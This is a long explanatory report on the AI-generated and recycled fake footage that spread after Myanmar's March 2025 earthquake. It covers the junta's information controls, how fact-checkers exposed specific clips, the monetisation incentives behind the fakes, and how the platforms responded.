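# AI-generated fake images and videos after Myanmar's March 2025 earthquake

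## Why was there so little reliable footage from the earthquake zone?

On 28 March 2025, at about 12:50 p.m. local time, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck central Myanmar. Its epicentre was in Sagaing Region, about 16 kilometres west of Mandalay, the country's second-largest city. Within a day, people around the world were watching AI-generated videos of ruined streets, fallen temples and dramatic rescues, made from text or a still image. These videos drew millions of views. Recycled footage (real pictures of other places or years, with false captions) circulated as well. Both had little competition because genuine pictures from the worst-hit parts of Myanmar were scarce.

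The earthquake damaged Sagaing, Mandalay, the capital Naypyitaw, southern Shan State and parts of Bago. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) found that communities in these areas were still recovering a year later. In Bangkok, about 1,000 kilometres from the epicentre, the shaking brought down a 30-storey tower under construction for Thailand's State Audit Office, killing 96 people.

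Official and independent counts of the dead in Myanmar still disagree. Min Aung Hlaing, the general who leads the country, gave the latest official figures of 3,818 dead and 5,104 injured at a first-anniversary ceremony in March 2026, according to China Daily's *Tragedy revisited* (2026). That month, the exile broadcaster Democratic Voice of Burma (DVB) reported at least 4,477 dead, 2,916 of them in Mandalay Region, in *Aftershock scares Mandalay residents two days before March 28 earthquake anniversary* (2026). The gap was much wider two days after the earthquake, when the military junta that took power in the February 2021 coup reported about 1,700 dead and some analysts expected as many as 10,000, according to Myanmar Now's *Myanmar junta blocks quake coverage as death toll jumps to 1,700*.

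### Control of information before the earthquake

The junta spent the four years before the earthquake closing the channels through which pictures of a disaster would normally leave the country. After the coup, it seized the telecommunications networks, raided newsrooms, revoked licences and detained dozens of journalists. Most independent outlets moved abroad. DW Akademie's *After the quake, Myanmar journalists still feel aftershocks* (2025) cites figures from the Independent Press Council Myanmar, which counted 73 independent media houses, of which 64 worked from exile and employed more than 1,400 Myanmar journalists.

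An outlet in exile needs someone inside the country to film and a connection to send the footage. Toe Zaw Latt of the news organisation Mizzima called this "one foot in, one foot out" in remarks published by the Columbia Journalism Review shortly after the earthquake. Money for the work inside Myanmar was already running out. DVB had drawn 15 to 20 per cent of its budget from American funding, and it cut staff when the Trump administration stopped much of that funding in early 2025. Voice of America's Burmese service, which people without internet could hear on shortwave radio, stopped broadcasting in the same month as the earthquake.

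By 2025 it had become much harder for ordinary people to make up for the missing reporters by posting video from their phones. In earlier crises, such as the Covid pandemic and the protests against the coup, Facebook users in Myanmar had posted enormous amounts of video, the New York Times reported on the day of the earthquake in *Myanmar's Internet Censorship Limits Information About Earthquake* (2025). But the junta had blocked the major social platforms and many news sites, and in 2024 it installed a national firewall to enforce the blocks. People got round them with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through a server elsewhere. In June and July 2024 the authorities targeted the most popular VPNs too, along with the encrypted messaging app Signal. By then more than a dozen telecommunications and internet companies had installed surveillance and censorship equipment for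 the military, and Myanmar was among the worst places in the world for internet freedom.

A Cybersecurity Law followed in January 2025. It codified broad censorship duties, limited what VPN providers may do and required companies to keep user data inside the country. Index on Censorship's *Myanmar's deadly earthquake highlights the country's media restrictions* (2025) goes further and calls the law a ban on using VPNs. A person in Mandalay who wanted to post a video to Facebook therefore had to get around a block first, using tools that the law restricted.

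An internet shutdown is blunter than a block because an authority deliberately cuts the service itself. The digital rights group Access Now counted at least 296 shutdowns worldwide in 2024, including 85 in Myanmar, more than in any other country (Walker, 2025, *In record year of internet shutdowns, Myanmar leads*, Voice of America). The military authorities imposed most of those in Myanmar. Such cuts often cover a single township. In late January 2025, local junta forces cut the internet and phone lines in Tamu, in Sagaing Region, while the air force was bombing nearby towns. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) describes that case and explains that Access Now combines network measurements with news reports and personal accounts. The group's counts are best read as minimums because it revises past years' totals as new cases come to light, and its worldwide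 figure for 2024 has since risen to 304.

### The ban on foreign journalists

Foreign television crews flew to Bangkok in the days after the earthquake, but most got no further. Silvia Squizzato of the Italian broadcaster Rai told Index on Censorship that a journalist visa takes at least three months. Bill Birtles of Australia's ABC went to the Myanmar embassy in Bangkok, where staff told him to write to a generic address at the Ministry of Information. The embassy could not start processing his papers until the ministry ordered it to.

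On 30 March the junta publicly refused to let foreign journalists in. Its spokesman, Major General Zaw Min Tun, said in an audio statement that they could not "come, stay, find shelter, or move around here", citing the lack of water, electricity and lodging. BNI's *Myanmar Junta Blocks International Media from Reporting on Earthquake, Citing Travel Difficulties* reports that several international news agencies had by then asked to enter. From 3 April the immigration ministry also suspended tourist visas but kept processing business visas, according to Myanmar Now's *Myanmar junta suspends tourist visas amid ongoing earthquake recovery* (2025). The suspension made it harder for reporters without press visas to enter as tourists, which was illegal and carried some risk.

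Power had failed across the region and families in Mandalay were sleeping in the street, but these shortages do not explain why the junta let in some reporters and not others. Index on Censorship found that the junta gave some access to state media from China and Russia, and the Taiwanese freelance journalist Will Yang told Parete, in *Eyes on the Quake Zone*, that Belarusian reporters were also let in. All three countries are friendly to the junta, and their reporters needed water and beds like anyone else's. Yang, like many press freedom advocates, concluded that the junta wanted to hide how poorly it was coping. The choice of reporters supports that conclusion, but it remains an inference, since the junta itself spoke only of danger and logistics.

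The ban also came too late to explain why genuine pictures were scarce on 28 and 29 March, when fakes were already spreading. The causes on those two days were the ordinary visa rules, the small number of reporters inside the country and the poor state of the network.

### Who could still report from inside

Agence France-Presse and Al Jazeera had small teams in Myanmar when the earthquake struck, and the Japanese broadcaster NHK also had staff there. An Associated Press photographer, Aung Shine Oo, took pictures of a damaged monastery in Naypyitaw that day. The BBC got a team in through India, and its correspondent Yogita Limaye worked undercover in Mandalay. She filmed at a collapsed Buddhist academy where dozens of monks had been sitting an exam, and at a hospital where the wounded lay in rows outdoors. Her team could not stay long at the hospital for fear that the authorities would detain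 them. According to CJR, she was apparently the first foreign journalist to reach the zone after the earthquake. Even then, reports from remoter places near the epicentre remained sparse.

Local reporters in hiding did most of the work. DW Akademie, the media development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, interviewed one of them under the pseudonym A Nyo. Police had arrested a reporter close to her on 27 March, and she was packing to move to another safe house when the earthquake struck and partly destroyed her home. She had no laptop and used a poor phone for interviews and notes. According to a DVB editor, its field reporters had to find a connection near a city, send their material, and delete everything from their devices before going home. About 60 per cent of DVB's news depended on such dispatches. The reporters covered their own faces and kept their interviewees' faces out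 of view. This protected everyone involved but gave people abroad less evidence for judging whether a clip was authentic.

Journalists knew they could be imprisoned if they were caught. In May 2023 the military arrested Sai Zaw Thaike, a photojournalist for Myanmar Now, while he was covering the destruction Cyclone Mocha had caused in Rakhine State, on the western coast. That September a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison on charges that included sedition and an offence under the Natural Disaster Management Law. He was still in Yangon's Insein Prison in November 2026, one of 17 journalists imprisoned in the country, according to DVB's *Jailed Myanmar journalist to be honoured with 2026 International Press Freedom Award* (2026).

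The wider restrictions have also outlasted the emergency. Min Aung Hlaing has since become president, and his government had restricted 97 media outlets by June 2026. Myanmar News' *PEC demands a revocation of the ban on Myanmar media outlets* calls it a "quasi-civilian junta government". During the 2025–26 elections, the authorities blocked 93 per cent of attempts to open major independent news sites and 98 per cent of attempts to reach Facebook, according to measurements in Mizzima's *Myanmar junta escalates internet censorship to unprecedented levels during national elections* (2026).

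### Network damage and deliberate shutdowns

Much commentary at the time did not distinguish between network outages caused by the earthquake and those the junta had already imposed. The two causes have different kinds of evidence behind them.

Cloudflare (2025), a company whose network delivers web content in more than 125 countries, saw internet traffic from Myanmar fall by around 40 per cent almost immediately after the earthquake. Compared with the previous week, traffic fell by 97 per cent in Naypyitaw, 90 per cent in Mandalay, 50 per cent in Bago and 38 per cent in Shan State. It also fell by 88 per cent in Ayeyarwady, a delta region well away from the epicentre, so the figures presumably reflect power and cable failures as much as the shaking itself. National traffic returned to its usual level within days, although two providers were still having trouble on 31 March.

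The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, published a graph of Cloudflare's data that showed a drop of 50 per cent. Cloudflare measures traffic in both bytes and requests, and the gap between 40 and 50 may be due to which measure, or which moment, each reading used. In *Myanmar Earthquake*, the Internet Society's commentary on the graph, Phokeer (2025) attributed the loss to physical damage to telecommunications infrastructure. He made a weaker claim about the junta, that its history of restrictions "raises concerns" that policy might be making matters worse. Traffic fell within moments of the shock, which points strongly to broken equipment and lost power, but the graph cannot show whether an official order then slowed the recovery somewhere.

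Phokeer also cites evidence of blocking from connection tests run inside Myanmar from 18 to 31 March, which recorded failures for Facebook Messenger, WhatsApp and Signal. The failures began before the earthquake, so the blocks were not a response to it, but the junta left them in place afterwards.

The internet shutdowns also seem to predate the earthquake. Access Now's *Joint statement* (2025), which a large group of digital rights organisations issued on 31 March, condemned the military for failing to lift its existing orders more than 48 hours after the earthquake. It did not allege a new order in response to the disaster. By the signatories' count, shutdown orders had affected over 100 townships, almost a third of the country, including areas that the earthquake hit hard. Context's *In Myanmar, internet shutdowns hinder earthquake aid response* (2025) reported that a third of the country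 had no internet. That is a stronger claim, because a township can count as affected without having been offline on 28 March. Benton Institute's *Myanmar's internet blackout is costing lives in earthquake-hit areas* specifically describes Sagaing as still under a strict communications blockade after the earthquake.

Cloudflare, however, reported no government-directed shutdowns anywhere in the world in the first quarter of 2025, even though the cut in Tamu fell within that period. The Tamu cut was probably too small to show up, since the loss of one rural township barely changes national traffic, and Cloudflare does not claim that its quarterly summary is complete. A place that was already offline before the earthquake would also add nothing to the drop in traffic on 28 March. The traffic data are therefore a good guide to the outages the earthquake caused, but they are unreliable for identifying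 the junta's earlier shutdowns.

Parties other than the junta also cut connections. Access Now's *One region, half the world's shutdowns* (2026) counts at least 95 shutdowns in Myanmar in 2025. It attributes 76 to the junta and most of the rest to armed groups fighting in the civil war and to the Thai and Chinese authorities.

At least some of the missing footage existed on phones and cameras in Mandalay, but the connection was too weak to send it. Yang had asked independent journalists with contacts in the city to get footage of its hospitals and closed airport. They got it and could exchange text messages with him, but the video files were too large, and none went through after a day of trying. VPNs did not make the connection any faster. Meanwhile, people elsewhere were sharing AI-generated pictures of the city.

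### The contrast with Bangkok

Bangkok, by contrast, had working networks, open platforms and no ban on foreign reporters, and real videos of the damage there quickly filled the internet. On the first day, Joe Freeman, Amnesty International's Myanmar researcher, told the New York Times that people had extensively documented the tremors and damage in Thailand, but that nobody yet had a clear picture of the losses in Myanmar and might not for some time. Foreign crews without visas for Myanmar added to the imbalance by covering the fallen tower in Bangkok, which they could reach.

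Thin Lei Win, a co-founder of Myanmar Now, told CJR that coverage in the first day or two was all about events in Thailand, "just because it was so much harder to get the news out" from Myanmar. People searching for the earthquake that weekend could therefore find plenty of genuine video, but nearly all of it came from Bangkok, 1,000 kilometres from the epicentre.

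## What was faked, and how did fact-checkers show it?

Many of the AI-generated videos that spread on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X showed polished aerial views of ruined temples, streets and bridges. In the two weeks after the earthquake, fact-checkers in Asia, Europe and Australia showed that these videos were fake, often working from different copies of the same clip.

### The ruined temples of Bagan

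Bagan, about 150 kilometres southwest of Mandalay, is an ancient city with one of the world's largest concentrations of Buddhist temples. A 2016 earthquake damaged its monuments, and on 28 March 2025 the Guardian reported that their fate this time was unknown. A TikTok account named Lee Media then posted short aerial clips of Bagan's pagodas surrounded by rubble. One had more than 430,000 views around 31 March, and another, apparently of the same scene, had more than 68,000.

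Jenny Hauser of the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, concluded that two videos showing Bagan in rubble were AI-generated. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Videos of UNESCO World Heritage Site Bagan in Myanmar reduced to rubble* sets out the evidence. Both clips had the logo of Wan, an AI video generator, in the bottom right corner. They looked highly polished and each lasted five seconds, whereas drone footage usually runs much longer. Figures on the ground vanished, in one clip just as a truck approached and in the other in the middle of a group of people. Debris lay around the pagodas and along dirt tracks, as though houses had collapsed there, but photographs of the Bagan plain show no houses around the monuments.

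These clues differ in strength. The logo identifies the tool, and no camera records a person vanishing mid-scene, so each clue comes close to proof. The missing houses show only that the place is not Bagan, and the footage could still be real but from somewhere else. A five-second clip could also have been trimmed from a real drone video. The fact-check also cited the lack of news from Bagan as a reason for doubt, but this was weak evidence because so few reporters could work in Myanmar.

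The rest of the Lee Media account would not have helped a suspicious viewer much. It had over 63,000 followers, described itself as sharing "random videos" and had reposted many clips of the earthquake, some of them authentic.

A similar clip spread well beyond TikTok. The six-second video shows, from high up, two pagodas buried in rubble among city buildings. On 29 March Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, wrote on X that it was an AI fake made with Wan and first posted on TikTok. By then it had drawn millions of views and appeared in news reports around the world. Fact Crescendo's *Viral Video of Myanmar Earthquake Aftermath Revealed as AI-Generated* (2025) reproduces his post and adds visual evidence. The pagodas resemble those of Bagan, but the background does not match Bagan, and Mandalay has no such pagodas in a setting like this. The cars are all identical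 and unlike those common in Myanmar. Debris covers the roofs of buildings that are otherwise undamaged, and the streets have no power lines.

Many viewers could not have seen the Wan logo because someone had cropped it out of the frame. Atkinson (2025) reported in *AI-generated videos go viral after deadly Myanmar earthquake*, for the Australian Associated Press, that a verified X user with 2.1 million followers shared a version without it. Pascal Siggelkow of the German broadcaster ARD used a reverse image search to find the original, which still had the watermark at its edge, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*.

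Reports of where the clip came from differ slightly. Fact Crescendo, citing Sardarizadeh, names the first poster as "lee.meedia7", while Eurovision News Spotlight gives Lee Media's handle as "lee.media7". On 3 April, Fact Crescendo wrote that the account no longer existed and that someone had probably created it to spread misinformation. Hauser had viewed lee.media7 on 31 March. Its owner or TikTok may have removed it in between, Fact Crescendo may have searched for a misspelled name, or there may have been two accounts. If there was only one account, its large following and real clips make it less likely that it was created to spread misinformation.

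Sardarizadeh's post did not say which news organisations had used the clip. In *Disasters and Disinformation*, Landicho and Trajano (2025) cite a BBC video as their source on a viral fake that wrongly placed temples in Mandalay. That fake is probably the same clip. The BBC's *Verified video shows widespread damage following Myanmar earthquake* is about genuine footage.

Taiwan's Formosa TV provides the best-documented case of a broadcaster airing an AI fake. It had removed the footage and apologised by 31 March. The OECD's *AI-Generated Footage Error in Myanmar Earthquake News* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects Taiwanese press reports on the mistake but does not identify the clip. Taiwan's broadcasting regulator told the station to check its facts and planned guidelines on AI for the third quarter of 2025. It issued guidance on AI in broadcasting on 10 June 2026, according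 to Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026). The guidance advises broadcasters to disclose AI-generated content in news clearly and consistently.

### The chasm in the street

Another widely shared fake came from a different generator and TikTok account. It put the text "Myanmar Earthquake 17M people Affected" over a compilation of aerial shots of broken bridges, a ruined city with a crater and streets with huge cracks. One Instagram post from 29 March, showing a chasm along a city road, had more than 1.7 million views when Atkinson checked it for an article published on 1 April.

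The British charity Full Fact examined each shot of the compilation in *Compilation video claiming to show Myanmar earthquake damage is likely AI*. The watermark of Runway, an American company that makes video generators, is visible in the first, second, sixth and seventh shots. In the other three, added text covers that corner of the frame, possibly on purpose. In all seven shots, the people stand completely still, even where smoke and fire are moving. That would fit a model having only partly animated a still picture, and it links the three shots without a visible watermark to the rest.

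A ten-second video that seems to be the chasm shot also circulated on its own on X and the Chinese platform Weibo. Radio Free Asia's *Does a video show aftermath of Myanmar earthquake in March?* (2025) traced its credit to the TikTok account @the.360.report, which often published AI-generated videos. Paul Liu, a Taiwanese cybersecurity expert, pointed to motionless pedestrians, unnaturally uniform smoke and uneven spacing between the characters on a red shop sign. A large heap of debris also lay beside buildings with too little damage to have produced it. A detection tool from Hive rated the video more than 95 per cent likely to be AI-generated.

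A reader sent the Indian fact-checkers Newschecker a 53-second clip over WhatsApp that also had a Runway watermark. Newschecker ran a reverse image search on the clip's main frames but found nothing, according to its article *Viral Video Claiming To Show Earthquake-Hit Myanmar Is AI-Generated*. Reverse image search can only match a picture with copies that have already been indexed, and there are no earlier copies of a newly generated video or of a genuine one that someone has just filmed. An empty result therefore cannot distinguish the two, so Newschecker relied on the watermark, the glossy texture and the nearly motionless people.

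### Fakes set in Bangkok

Some of the most-watched fakes were about Thailand, where real footage was plentiful. A TikTok video of a badly damaged skyscraper had over 780,000 views when de Graaf and Muros (2025) examined it in *Fact check* for the German broadcaster DW. The facade has a large hole, but the rooms behind it look intact and there is no debris on the ground. Cars pass through pedestrians, and halfway through the video a white lane marking starts to move across the road.

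Siggelkow examined a similar video in which a half-destroyed high-rise leans far to one side above a row of fire engines. One man walks straight through a vehicle. Siggelkow also noted that no other footage showed a building like it. Looking for other footage is more useful in central Bangkok, where dozens of people with working phones would have filmed a leaning tower, than in a place like Bagan.

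Two clips together had the highest view count recorded in any of these fact-checks. A Facebook page called Chris And Jasmin posted them from 4 April with the caption "Pray for Thailand". One showed a fissure running through a ruined street and the other a tall building shaking apart. VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025), from the Philippines, reported that they had 10.4 million views by about 10 April. The originals, which an Instagram page named bestonly.ai published in March, had the watermark of the generator Invideo AI at the top left. It had been cropped out of the Facebook versions. When commenters on Facebook raised doubts, the publisher insisted the videos were not AI and told people to "go read the news".

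The scarcity of real footage made fake pictures of Mandalay harder to refute, but it doesn't fully explain why the fakes succeeded. A dramatic clip could reach millions even when real video of the city it supposedly showed was easy to find.

### Videos older than the earthquake

Reverse image search works best when a fake is older than the event in its caption. One clip shows a massive cloud of water rolling from the sea towards houses. Facebook users shared it in Hindi as heartbreaking footage from Bangkok. In *Viral Video Claiming Bangkok Earthquake Aftermath Is AI-Generated*, published by the Indian site BOOM, Bhardwaj (2025) traced the clip to an Instagram post of 8 January 2025. A visual effects artist known for AI videos had posted it with a caption describing a volcanic eruption off Italy. Factly (2025) also dated the video to January.

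But a search does not always find the original. DFRAC's *Fact Check* (2025) traced a clip of violent waves engulfing a town, possibly the same one, only to an X post of 19 February about volcanic activity on the Greek island of Santorini. The date proved that the clip did not show the March earthquake, but not whether the scene had ever been filmed. The volcanic activity was real and had been in the news, so a fact-checker who stopped there could have concluded that the clip was genuine footage from Greece with a false caption. DFRAC also ran it through Hive's detection tool, which rated it 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated.

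Another video shared as earthquake footage showed a dog leading rescuers to a baby under rubble. It could not have shown the earthquake, because a copy had been on YouTube since 7 March, three weeks earlier. Social media users had also presented it as a scene from Gaza. To check whether it was AI-generated, Newschecker (2025) examined the footage and found that the dog and the baby were blurred and moved unnaturally. It also ran the video through two detection tools. DeepWare gave a 97 per cent probability that it was a deepfake, and SightEngine gave a 73 per cent likelihood that it was AI-generated.

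Such a gap is unsurprising, because each tool compares the statistical patterns in a file with those in the real and generated material it was trained on, and each developer uses different material. The two tools may also have been measuring different things, because "deepfake" often means a manipulated face rather than a wholly generated scene. A score of 97 per cent does not mean that the tool is right 97 times out of 100 on videos like this one. That would depend on its error rate on compressed, reposted clips of disasters, which the fact-checks do not give. The scores are useful support for other evidence but a poor basis for judging a video on their own.

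### The picture of split ground

Fact-checkers relied on detection tools most for a picture of a vast crack in the earth. A Thai Facebook page called Asa Pathum had posted it as an image of the Sagaing Fault, which runs through central Myanmar, and by 29 March users had shared the post more than 1,100 times. Thai PBS, Thailand's public broadcaster, searched for the picture with Google Lens and found two other copies, both later than the Facebook post (*Verified*, 2025). A detection tool then attributed the picture to the image generator Midjourney with 99 per cent certainty. Thai PBS also found a real formation resembling the picture, but it is in Shanxi, China.

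The picture kept spreading after it was debunked. Fact Crescendo's *AI-Generated Visualization of Earth's Crack Misleadingly Linked to Myanmar's Earthquake* (2025) documents posts of it in Thai, Khmer, Chinese and English, and by then it was also circulating as a video. One Thai Facebook reel had more than 20,000 shares. Fact Crescendo ran its own check with SightEngine but took the attribution to Midjourney from Thai PBS, so the two articles are not fully independent. Neither found a watermark or identified the person who made the picture. The verdict is very likely correct, but the evidence is weaker than for the Bagan clips.

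### Recycled footage

Fact-checkers also found old images and videos presented as scenes of the earthquake. Radio Free Asia found that a photograph of a broken road, shared widely in Burmese-language posts, came from New Zealand in 2011. Another image of a cracked road, which users said was in the Thai city of Chiang Mai, showed damage from a 2011 earthquake in Myanmar's Shan State. A child who seemed to be trapped under rubble was playing at a hole in a wall in a TikTok video from October 2024. The Taiwan FactCheck Center traced one supposed collapse in Myanmar to the demolition of a damaged building in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake. Someone had flipped the picture horizontally, which can make a copy harder for a search engine to match.

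The hardest of these to verify was a video of water flooding a street and sweeping people away, supposedly in Bangkok. The March earthquake did cause the flooding, but the street was in China's Yunnan province. De Graaf and Muros searched for a screenshot on the search engine TinEye and found an early post by the Dutch outlet BNO News that gave the location as Yunnan. They then found the copyright holder's page, which named a road near the border with Myanmar, and compared other videos of the incident to identify the surveillance camera that had probably recorded it. AI detection tools would not have exposed the false caption, because the video was real.

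Some posts mixed real earthquake footage with AI-generated shots and footage from elsewhere. The Taiwan FactCheck Center (2025) analysed a compilation of four minutes and 28 seconds that began with the ruined temples from Wan. Other parts showed the Jabalia refugee camp in Gaza, which a Palestinian journalist had filmed in January. The Center described most of the footage as AI-generated, but according to the time codes it published, real scenes from the earthquake take up about 163 seconds, Gaza about 44 and AI-generated shots about 47. A viewer who recognised one of the real scenes might well have trusted the rest.

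Most of these fact-checks dealt with posts for audiences outside Myanmar. Digital Insight Lab, a grassroots group that runs Facebook pages against misinformation and hate speech in Myanmar, told Context that it had seen the same mixture, with some viral posts using videos from Syria and Malaysia and others using scenes created entirely by AI. The group gave no figures, and nobody else has measured what share of the false pictures was AI-generated. Counting fact-checks would not give a reliable estimate, because fact-checkers choose clips that are popular or suspicious.

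The view counts do not measure how many people the fakes deceived, because a platform can count the same person several times and also counts people who scroll past or watch without believing the video. According to de Graaf and Muros, users often point out in comments that such videos are AI-generated. But a university professor shared one of the more realistic fakes on X, apparently without questioning it.

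### How well the clues have aged

There seems to be no published test of these clues on 2026 video generators, so one can only judge each clue by what it depends on. Frozen crowds, vanishing pedestrians and badly spaced lettering were weaknesses of early 2025 generators. A man walking through a vehicle would still expose a fake today, but better generators make such errors less often, and a clip without them may still be false. Length was already a poor guide in 2025, when fakes lasting 53 seconds and more than two minutes circulated alongside five-second ones.

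A visible generator watermark is strong evidence that a clip is AI-generated. Its absence means very little, since within days people cropped out the marks of Wan and Invideo and covered Runway's with text. Developers have to keep updating detection tools for new generators, so a tool that did well on a clip from 2025 may not do well on one made now.

Earlier copies, photographs of the place and independent footage of the same event should be more reliable evidence than visual errors, because they do not depend on the generator making mistakes. But a model that starts from a real photograph of Mandalay can produce ruins in which the streets and temples match the city. To expose such a fake, a fact-checker would need genuine pictures of the same streets after the earthquake, and hardly any were getting out in the first two days.

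## Who spread the fakes, and what did the platforms do?

Fakes often became famous through someone other than the person who generated them. Fact-checkers followed several clips from one account to the next, but nobody has publicly identified the people behind the main accounts.

### From the first post to a mass audience

The "Pray for Thailand" clips are the easiest to trace. They went from the Instagram page bestonly.ai to the Facebook page Chris And Jasmin. VERA Files found that people shared the Facebook versions 4,500 times. A Filipino Facebook user and two YouTube channels, one of them named Viral blogs, also reposted them. Chris And Jasmin had existed since May 2020, so nobody created it to exploit the earthquake. Its owner denied that the clips were AI-generated. The owner may have been lying, or may have found the clips already cropped and believed they were real.

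The Wan clip of ruined temples also spread from TikTok to X, where the verified user whom Atkinson described had about 33 times as many followers as Lee Media. X sells verification by subscription, so the badge did not guarantee accuracy.

The Runway compilation spread across more services. Full Fact found it on Facebook, Instagram, Threads and X, and similar clips reached WhatsApp and Weibo. Meta's label on a Facebook post does not appear when the video is posted on Weibo or X, so fact-checkers in several countries had to debunk the same pictures again.

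Some creators did nothing deceptive about the earthquake. Bhardwaj traced the wave clip to a visual effects artist, but Facebook users falsely linked it to Bangkok. Lee Media is harder to judge because it mixed real and AI-generated clips.

### How a fake can earn money

Victoire Rio, the founder of the tech policy non-profit What To Fix, had spent much of the previous decade working on tech accountability in Myanmar. On the day of the earthquake, she searched social media for pictures to understand what her friends were going through. Rio recounts in *Beyond Content* (2025) that she found old images from places like Turkey and Syria, and an AI-generated picture that placed the temples of Myanmar's central plain in a city. She says the motive is money. Searches surge after a disaster, and people who earn from views supply whatever the searchers want to see. They need no connection to the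 country and can use the same tools for the next disaster.

They earn through revenue sharing, in which a platform pays creators part of its advertising income. The guide *Social Media Monetization* describes the usual steps. When an account reaches a minimum audience and level of engagement, the platform prompts the account's administrator to apply. Eligibility also depends on the administrator's country and sometimes on the account's language. The administrator accepts a contract, and the platform reviews the account. The platform then bases the payment on the posts' performance, subtracts fees, applies any restrictions and transfers the money at regular intervals.

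A false clip with ten million views can therefore earn as much as a true one, unless the platform notices and withholds the money. Even an account too small to qualify for payment has a reason to post fakes, because one viral video may bring it the audience it needs.

These schemes were large and growing fast when the earthquake struck. What To Fix's *Social Media Monetization 2025* (2025) reports that platforms shared more than $20 billion in 2024, and that the number of accounts in Facebook's programmes rose from 2 million to 3.1 million in a year. The 3.1 million covers Facebook alone, though press reports have given it as the total for Meta, which also owns Instagram. Facebook's number had passed 5 million by May 2025, according to What To Fix's *New Incentives, Evolving Threats*, which argues that competition for creators led platforms to enrol accounts quickly and check them poorly.

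Rio estimates that platforms paid over 6 million accounts in total. The average was roughly $3,300 per account for the year, but that is a poor guide to what any one account made. Platforms do not disclose whom they paid, how much, or for which posts.

The totals also don't show that any particular earthquake fake made money. Rio told Context that "a vast volume" of the disinformation circulating about Myanmar was financially motivated, but this is an expert's judgement and she gave no percentage. The same article reports her estimate that fraudsters can make tens of thousands of dollars, which comes from earlier crises such as the 2021 coup. Nobody seems to have published earnings for any single clip about the earthquake.

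Atkinson found that many of the posts carried hashtags unrelated to the earthquake, such as "#viralchallenge" and "#trendingpost". This is indirect evidence that the people who added them wanted reach, but people seek reach for followers and attention as well as for money. When fake AI videos of floods and storms spread in China in 2026, the authorities said that people had made them to gain followers, according to Haberler's *Çin'de sahte AI felaket videoları endişesi* (2026).

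Landicho and Trajano also blame profiteers seeking advertising revenue, but give no payment records. Meta publishes a list of the accounts in its monetisation programmes, and What To Fix archives it, so a researcher may be able to check whether the page Chris And Jasmin was enrolled in April 2025. That would show whether the page could earn from its posts, but not how much it received.

### Was it a political influence operation?

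A government or political group could have spread the fakes to shape opinion, and Meta found a covert network aimed at Myanmar in the same quarter as the earthquake. Meta removed 157 Facebook accounts, 19 pages, one group and 17 Instagram accounts that originated in China (*Adversarial Threat Report*, 2025). The operators posed as locals. Those targeting Myanmar supported the junta and criticised the resistance, while other clusters targeted Taiwan and Japan. Only about 7,800 accounts followed the pages across all three countries.

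Meta did not link this network to the earthquake or to any AI-generated video. The only AI material it described was profile photos. But the report covers January to March 2025, a period that ended three days after the earthquake, so it is weak evidence about what anyone did in April.

The content of the fakes is a better reason to doubt that they were part of a political campaign. Propaganda for the junta would probably show soldiers rescuing people, and propaganda against it would probably show victims left without help. The best-documented clips showed broken streets, ruined temples and leaning towers, with captions that neither praised nor blamed anyone, and several were set in Bangkok. A political campaign might still post such clips to build an audience for later use. What To Fix also found that political actors use revenue sharing to fund their work, so even proof that the posters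 were paid would not rule out a political purpose.

Separate political falsehoods about the earthquake also circulated. Posts on Weibo claimed that the United States had given Myanmar no support while China and Russia had promptly sent rescuers and supplies. Radio Free Asia rated this false, partly because the US embassy had announced up to $2 million for relief on 30 March. It did not tie the rumour to a state-run network, and the claim did not depend on an AI-generated video.

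One X user blamed the earthquake on HAARP, a research transmitter in Alaska that some conspiracy theorists believe can cause natural disasters. De Graaf and Muros debunked both that theory and the AI-generated skyscraper in one article. They wrote that the makers of such videos mostly want to "generate clicks, or confuse people". The desire for clicks fits the known facts better, and no public evidence connects the AI fakes to an influence operation.

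### What the platforms said and did

Meta told Context that it removes posts that violate its policies and works with partners to debunk false claims and move them down the feed. TikTok said that it had proactively removed inaccurate posts after the earthquake and directed users to credible sources. It also said that its moderators and fact-checking partners worked in more than 50 languages. In their reported comments, neither company said how many posts it had removed or labelled. X and YouTube do not appear to have commented publicly on the earthquake fakes, although both carried copies.

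By 2024, Meta, TikTok and YouTube all required users to disclose realistic AI-generated video, and the platforms could add labels themselves when they detected it. But disclosure rules rely on the honesty of the person posting, and someone who has cropped out a watermark is unlikely to declare that the video is fake.

Some evidence suggests that Facebook labelled at least a few of the fakes but still showed them on its Crisis Response page for the earthquake. Facebook opens these pages after major disasters so that people can mark themselves safe, ask for or offer help, and read posts about the event. What To Fix's *Crisis Response-ability* (2025) found posts on the Myanmar page that Facebook had elsewhere marked as AI-generated misinformation. The help section also carried scams. What To Fix did not count the posts, and it inferred from what it saw that nobody was moderating the page.

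There is less evidence that platforms removed the fakes. The TikTok account behind the temple clip seems to have disappeared, but its owner may have deleted it. No one has published a systematic check of how many of the debunked clips stayed up, or for how long.

Access Now's Eliška Pírková told Context that platforms have a heightened duty of care in a crisis and should head off misinformation instead of relying on community groups to report it afterwards. She said local organisations often had to flag false posts and press the companies to act while also dealing with the disaster itself. The companies' comments in the same article partly answer her. TikTok said it had acted proactively, but without figures it is impossible to tell how much this reduced the work of local groups. The 50 languages it cited also do not show how many of its moderators could read Burmese, which is what mattered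 here.

### Fact-checkers' ratings and Meta's January 2025 decision

Full Fact rated the Runway compilation "altered" as part of Meta's third-party fact-checking, in which outside organisations rate posts on Meta's services. Meta can label posts with this rating and show them to fewer people, but Full Fact's article does not establish what Meta did with each copy.

Meta's rules, as quoted in What To Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026), also bar a post from earning money once a fact-checker has rated it "false". Accounts that repeatedly share content rated "false or altered" may lose the ability to earn at all. This wording leaves unclear whether a single "altered" rating would have stopped the compilation from earning.

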